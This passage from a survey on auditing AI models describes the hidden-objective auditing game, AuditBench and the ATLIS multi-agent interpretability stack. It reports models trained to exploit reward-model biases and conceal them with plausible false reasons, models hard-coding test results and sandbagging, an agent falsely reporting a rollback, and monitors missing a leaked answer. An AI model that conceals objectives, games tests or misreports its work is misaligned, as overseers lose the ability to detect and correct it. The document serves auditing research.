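where r is the score. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Training on these scores also reinforces responses that score well only because the reward model has a fault. If it overrates long answers, the language model learns to write long answers.

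Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases of this kind, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that had supposedly found these biases in all reward models. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

The biases left out of this further training help show whether the model had one objective or many separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and held five biases out of the training. Training on the others also made the model exploit these five more often, although no example had rewarded it for doing so. Separate habits would be unlikely to spread this way, so the result supports a common objective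 of pleasing reward models.

### What questioning the model revealed

In one conversation, a user asked the rebuilt model why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28. Before its concealment training, the model attributed the habit to a bias in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. After the training, it replied that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. The model still had the habit, so its second reply gave a plausible reason but omitted the cause. Hiding the cause also fitted the objective, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in training.

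Sheshadri and colleagues then had another model question the rebuilt one in 100 short conversations. Admissions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

Auditors can also prompt a model in ways that its concealment training did not cover. They can have it write the user's next message, or complete a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. In the original model, the first method produced information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. At the higher rate, 20 independent samples would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one with such information. But the third-person prompt in the replication mentions chocolate in recipes and asks for the root cause, so the auditor must already have noticed the chocolate, and must then pick the true cause out of many fluent guesses. In the rebuilt model,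 neither method worked after the concealment training.

Ordinary conversation could reveal the chocolate, the odds and the unwanted film recommendations. Even a complete list of these behaviours would fit at least two explanations: the developer rewarded each habit separately, or the model learned a general aim and worked out what that aim required. To tell these apart, an auditor could describe another invented reward-model bias in the prompt and check whether the model started to exploit it. This test could confirm the right hypothesis, but the behaviours did little to suggest it, so she would have no reason to try the test unless she already suspected that reward models were involved.

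### Replacing the human teams with agents

Four teams are too few to compare auditing tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, had the same problem, with only one team of auditors and ten models. Several techniques looked promising, but only when the researchers tried them after the game, knowing which models were underperforming.

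In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could play the game repeatedly from the same starting point. An agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

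Pooling works only if somebody can recognise the right answer. If ten independent runs each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, but an auditor would still have to choose between ten reports. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on a new problem.

### The rerun with text readouts

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test their text readouts, which turn activations into English. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because the model had no knowledge of the original game. They gave it various combinations of tools, including conversation, a sparse autoencoder, text readouts and a search of the training data. The autoencoder and the text readouts were trained on general text that did not include the invented documents.

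The agent had to find the root cause and as many of the resulting behaviours as it could. It won if its report established that the target model had learned of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The report could do this by naming the Oxford study or by giving internal evidence that the model labelled its behaviour as a reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports after two researchers had hand-graded 22 of them to adjust the marking rules. The researchers also added a rule to credit evidence from internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. That was reasonable, but the win rates therefore depend partly on what the researchers accepted as proof.

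| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding text readouts | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | No gain, since search alone worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the method. In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the model's activations throughout the response, and found text about "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

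The readouts helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen with the root cause, but they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. Even so, at least 85 per cent of runs without training data failed.

A real auditor might do worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activations from a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't have known to choose that layer. Readouts from a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

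The readouts also don't show whether the model was drawing on its training about reward models when it added the chocolate. The network that writes the readouts started as a copy of the target model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It might have detected an odd recipe in the activation and added the study from its own training. The auditor would still have a correct lead, but weaker evidence about the activation. Researchers could test this by taking activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku that wrote a chocolate recipe on request and feeding them to the same network. If the readouts still mentioned the study, that information probably came from the network that wrote them.

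### Why the training data gave the answer so quickly

The invented documents stated the cause in plain English. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. They won more often than agents with the full training data, which included the same documents. The agents with full access did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently expecting misalignment to start there.

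The earlier success of sparse autoencoders also depended on these documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in the July 2025 experiments, agents could win with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents, but failed with one trained without them. They suggest that the autoencoder may in effect have been a complicated way to search the training data. If so, some of the success credited to model internals came from the documents.

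The replication complicates this conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents, and found a feature that was active both on the documents about the biases and when the rebuilt model quoted populations, recommended films or urged people to vote. This feature may link the behaviours to their cause. However, in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its label would not have pointed to reward models. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

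Developers also have earlier versions of the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's token predictions before and after further training. On the rebuilt model, it easily found words, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 biases. This gives an auditor a list of unusual topics, but she still has to work out what connects them.

### Finding a behaviour and finding its cause

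Results from a wider set of models seem to favour tools that use only the model's text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

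| What the agent had in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that sets up prompts for the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model mattered because the agent used these methods poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own passages, it never tried the method. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

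Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly to conceal it. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made little difference or lowered the rate.

These figures don't contradict the results of the hidden-objective game, because the agents were looking for different things. In *AuditBench*, the answer is a behaviour, which an auditor can see if she finds the right prompt. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an agent limited to conversation identified this in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent had a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for regulation, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With helper-written passages, it succeeded in 15. In the game with 52 biases,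 the agent could see chocolate in a recipe without suspecting any connection to reward models.

Internal evidence can also fail to lead agents to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

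### Training history as an explanation

The action, decision, model and meta levels all concern a system that already exists. An execution log starts when the run starts, and an activation shows the model's state at one point in a text. None of the four levels includes the documents that gave the model its objective, although a readout may reveal what the model learned from those documents. A scheme with only these levels therefore leaves out the evidence that made the cause easiest to find.

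An agent's training history can explain why it reasons as it does, which is a separate question from what its actual reasoning was. Suppose an intervention shows that the shop's agent refused the kettle refund because of the sale label. The staff may still want to know why the agent treats sale items this way. If they find that every refused request in its training examples involved a sale item, they can correct the examples and check other agents trained on them.

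But if every refused request was also late, those examples can't show which rule the agent learned. Barez and colleagues note that methods for tracing behaviour to training data don't examine the computation inside the model. Researchers increasingly use evidence from inside the model to suggest where a behaviour came from, then check that suggestion against the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a fault that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations repeatedly came to 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and they report that readouts helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data. As with the replies in Russian, the training data explained behaviour that seemed inexplicable from the conversation alone.

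Finding a suspicious document is weaker evidence of the cause than changing the training and observing the result. In the auditing game, the researchers knew the documents mattered because they had added them to produce the behaviour. For ordinary training data, the most direct test is to remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is expensive for a large model.

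### Whether a planted objective is a fair test

A planted objective may be unusually easy to find. The researchers wrote documents that explicitly described the biases, whereas an objective that develops in ordinary training may come from millions of examples that never mention it. Anthropic acknowledges that there might be no specific data to find. Narrow additional training may also leave traces that are easier to read than those of a behaviour that develops gradually.

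The hidden objective may also be unusually hard to find, because the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. Real models could fall anywhere between open sabotage and trained concealment.

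How researchers plant a behaviour affects the results of an audit. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2 per cent for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger kind. The hidden-objective model learned about its biases from documents, so its results may overstate how well some tools work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends building test models through a process that could plausibly produce the same fault in a real model, which should make the two models' internal representations more alike.

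Researchers also need to check whether they could have found the answer through clever prompting, without access to the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues train some models to explain their decisions correctly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. A tool adds little if it helps only when the model already explains itself correctly.

The best evidence about behaviours that nobody planted gives little support for internal tools. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts and sampled new responses to find out what affected it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Text readouts, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved its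 predictions over reading the transcript alone. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but almost never described a causal link between them.

Most of these behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading names, and the transcript usually showed the relevant information. In the hidden-objective game, the cause was outside the transcript, so the tools could help more. A fairer comparison would use natural faults caused by the training data, such as the replies in Russian, and give one group of auditors only the transcripts and another both the transcripts and the readouts.

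## ATLIS: a proposal to stack the levels for AI agents

The auditors of the hidden objective examined one model, but many companies connect several agents that pass work to one another, so a fault can start in one agent and show up in another. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that explaining single outputs is not enough for such systems. They propose the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack (ATLIS), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's steps. The work comes mainly from the Vector Institute in Toronto.

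### Five layers and five stages

ATLIS has five layers of analysis. Each layer has a task at each of five stages: before deployment, during deployment, in normal operation, when responding to an incident, and when learning from it. The table, based on the diagram in the Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, gives the tasks for two of these stages.

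| Layer | In normal operation | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural monitoring | Compare the agents' actions with their usual pattern | Judge how serious the incident is and find the actions involved |
| 2. Circuit analysis | Sample a few internal signals | Trace the failure to activations and circuits |
| 3. Linking circuits to reasoning | Compare written reasoning with the expected pattern | Find the planning step or use of memory that went wrong |
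| 4. Multi-agent analysis | Watch messages, delegation and shared resources | Decide whether the fault began in one agent or between agents |
| 5. Safety and alignment | Check actions against limits, then log, warn, block or shut down | Contain the harm and bring in a person |

Before deployment, engineers run test scenarios, map the model's circuits, and set communication and safety rules. During deployment, they record what normal operation looks like, including typical activations. Any fault already present becomes part of this baseline, so later monitoring won't flag it. After an incident, the engineers use what they learned to adjust the monitoring and the safety limits.

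Only the analyses that need little compute run all the time. Engineers run full circuit analysis offline after an alert, using activations recomputed from the recorded text. They need the exact text and the same version of the model, so a hospital that rents its model from a provider would need the provider's help.

### The palliative care example

Zhu and colleagues outline a case in which a hospital's AI system drifts in how it refers patients to palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. Layer 1 flags the drift. Layers 2 to 4 trace it to the way the system weights its memory and to a handoff, and Layer 5 checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician. The Vector Institute labels the case "illustrative", and because it is not a trial, it provides no evidence that the layers would find the cause.

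An example with invented details shows what each layer would have to do. A memory agent stores notes on each patient and writes a summary, which a referral agent reads to decide whether to refer the patient. The referral agent normally refers 30 of every 100 seriously ill patients. Then one software update makes the memory agent give more weight to old notes, and another shortens its summaries by leaving out dates. A patient who wanted every possible treatment a year ago, but has since changed her mind, is now described in the summary as wanting "active treatment". After the two updates, referrals fall to 18 of every 100 seriously ill patients.

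**Layer 1.** Ordinary statistics are enough to detect the fall in referrals. If nothing had changed, 18 or fewer referrals among 100 patients would occur about once in 200 months. But a hospital that tracks 50 independent measures this way should expect a false alarm every four or five months, and each one would trigger the resource-intensive analysis. The alert also doesn't show that the system is at fault, since that month's patients may have been less ill.

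At **Layer 2**, researchers might find a feature for "wants treatment" in the referral agent and show that suppressing it leads to more referrals. Methods for this exist, although attribution graphs fail to explain most prompts. The explanation would be faithful but miss the fault, because the referral agent responded sensibly to the summary it received.

In **Layer 3**, someone would have to connect that feature to a step such as "respect the patient's wishes", and then to the use of an old note. ATLIS assumes this is possible, but there is no established method for doing it across an agent's whole run.

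**Layer 4.** An investigator compares the summary with the notes behind it and sees that the dates are missing. This needs a log of the notes the memory agent retrieved and the messages it sent, which existing software can record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent.

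To find out whether the missing dates mattered, engineers could rerun the same 100 cases with each update undone. Suppose the number of referrals is as follows.

| | Summaries with dates | Summaries without dates |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory weighting | 30 | 28 |
| New memory weighting | 29 | 18 |

Either update alone leads to one or two lost referrals, so testing each separately would probably have raised no concern, but together they lead to twelve. If the summary has dates, the referral agent can discount an old note, and if the notes are recent, the dates hardly matter. Because the combination causes the problem, undoing either update would nearly solve it.

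**Layer 5.** Software can already block an action or hold it for review, but a rule about single actions would not help here because each decision not to refer looks permissible. The hospital would need a limit on the overall referral rate, chosen in advance.

Under ATLIS, engineers would also use what they learn to change the faulty circuits and prevent a repeat. This is the most speculative step, because finding a circuit does not by itself provide a safe way to change it.

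### Whether explanations of single models miss the cause

The details of the hospital example are chosen to fit the central claim of *Position*, so a real accident offers better support. Dazeley and colleagues cite preliminary findings about an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The car's system detected her six seconds before the impact. At 1.3 seconds it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber did not allow the system to brake in an emergency, in order to avoid erratic driving. An explanation of why the system determined that braking was necessary would not have revealed that this had no effect on the brakes, but it might have explained why the system took more than four seconds after detecting her to do so. Investigators therefore needed to understand both the model and its connection to the brakes.

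In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why explaining each component separately doesn't explain the whole system. Highlighted pixels, attention weights and tool logs have no common scale, so an investigator can't easily compare them. An error in reading an image at step 1 may narrow the agent's plan at step 3, affect its choice of tool at step 5 and cause a visible failure only at step 8. If a system serves many users at once, it can be hard to tell which explanations belong to the request that failed.

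They also argue that Shapley values can't divide the blame among components. The method compares combinations with and without each part, but most agent systems don't work when a part is missing. If only the complete system of n parts succeeds, every part gets a share of 1/n, whichever one is faulty. This objection applies to removing parts but not to replacing them. In the hospital reruns, engineers swapped each update for the earlier version, and all four combinations worked. The new memory weighting loses 1 referral if it comes first and 10 if it comes after the loss of dates, so its share is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The share for the missing dates is (2 + 11)/2 = 6.5. These shares add up to the 12 lost referrals, but they don't show that undoing either update alone would recover at least 10 of them.

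Methods for single models can also help trace a fault from one agent to another. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a "feature" in an attribution method can be a signal from another agent. If the hospital's engineers deleted "wants active treatment" from the summary and the referral agent then made the referral, they would know to trace that sentence back to the memory agent.

Experiments have not yet tested the central claim well. *From Features to Actions* compares logs with attribution, but it doesn't show what careful explanations of each model in a group would miss.

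In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tested circuit methods on a web agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On each page, the agent received a list of possible actions. Of the 2,071 actions it produced, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

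The researchers strengthened some of the model's internal parts and weakened others. The best combination they found corrected 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, it would correct about 60 of the 2,071 actions and spoil about 34. Other tests showed that the list of actions influenced the agent's choice, but did not identify which properties of the list caused the errors.

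Aghzal and colleagues conclude that an agent's plan depends on many parts of the network and develops over many steps, whereas circuit methods work best when a few parts determine one output. Comparisons are also harder, because each action changes the text the model reads next. These findings are a serious problem for Layers 2 and 3 of ATLIS, at least with current methods. They are weaker support for the central claim, because the invented actions came from a single model.

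### Why the models still matter

A record of the whole system can show where a failure began without showing why the model acted as it did at that point. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that existing methods monitor agents from the outside, and that logs are available only after the model has acted. An early mistake with a tool can change everything that follows, so a warning based on the model's internals before it acts would be more useful than a complete log afterwards.

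In the hospital, restoring the dates would bring the referrals back. But if the referral agent treats every undated statement as current, an undated note about an allergy or a next of kin could cause a different failure. The engineers would have to vary that agent's inputs or examine its activations to find the general fault. Zhu and colleagues accept that explanations of components are essential for understanding individual modules, and their case is strongest as an argument that such explanations are not enough.

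### The cost of checking everything

Analysing every case at every layer would be too expensive for most organisations, which is the reason for escalation. If monitoring costs m per case, a share a of cases triggers a full analysis, and each full analysis costs d, then

average cost per case = m + a × d

Suppose monitoring costs 1 cent per case, a full analysis costs 500 euros, and 1 in 1,000 cases triggers one. The average cost is then about 51 cents per case, so 10,000 cases cost about 5,100 euros. Fully analysing all of them would cost 5 million euros.

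Fully analysing only flagged cases saves work but can miss failures that look normal from outside. When Claude Mythos Preview submitted a leaked answer with a widened confidence interval, the answer would have given a behavioural monitor little reason to flag it. The hospital could also send ten unflagged cases for full analysis, but if 1 in 1,000 unflagged cases hides a fault, the chance of finding one is only about 1 per cent. Layer 2's light sampling of internal signals is therefore important. It could catch some of these failures if engineers know which signals to sample and how often those signals appear in harmless runs.

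### ATLIS and other schemes

Layer 1 of ATLIS works mostly at the action level for one agent, and Layer 4 does the same for several. Layer 2 is the model level, and Layer 3 is meant to connect the model level to the decision level. Layer 5 is mainly a means of control, since blocking an action doesn't explain it. ATLIS has no meta level because no layer collects the agents' reports about themselves, such as how confident they say they are.

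FINOS, the finance industry's open-source foundation, sets out a different scheme in *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, with tiers from 0 to 3. At Tier 0, an organisation keeps almost no records and relies on human review. Tier 1 covers what happened but not why. Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call and, where feasible, a confidence score. Tier 3, for high-risk uses, adds real-time monitoring and protection against tampering.

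| Evidence or subject | ATLIS | Dazeley and colleagues | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | Layers 1 and 4 | No separate level | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Written or stated reasons | Layer 3 | All levels | Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Model internals | Layers 2 and 3 | Some methods at the lowest level | None |
| Stated confidence | None | No separate level | Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Other agents | Layer 4: messages and delegation | Higher levels: beliefs about others | Tiers 2 and 3: links between decisions |

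Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations by their content. Their imagined explanations for the Uber car's behaviour include that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, that it wanted to stay in its lane for an exit, and that it believed the pedestrian was giving way. These concern the car's input, its goal and its view of someone else, respectively. None matches the preliminary findings, so a richer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. They want systems to explain themselves without experts having to inspect log files, but they also say people should be able to verify how a system produced its answer. The Replit agent's false claim about the rollback is a good reason to insist on that check.

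The FINOS tiers are the easiest of the three to put into practice because they need no access to a model's internals. But the "why" in Tier 2 is the agent's written reasoning, which can leave out what changed a decision. FINOS also warns that some providers hide their models' reasoning, so their customers cannot fully comply with Tier 3.

Other proposals focus on what investigators should receive. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) suggest a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome, with a summary of the plan, the tool calls, and fingerprints of the evidence. Their survey, which shares an author with ATLIS, lists coordination between agents among the critical gaps in current methods. It offers no new experiments either. In a useful trial, researchers would plant known faults in a group of agents, some within a single model and some in the handoffs, and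 compare how often investigators find each kind with logs alone and with the full stack.
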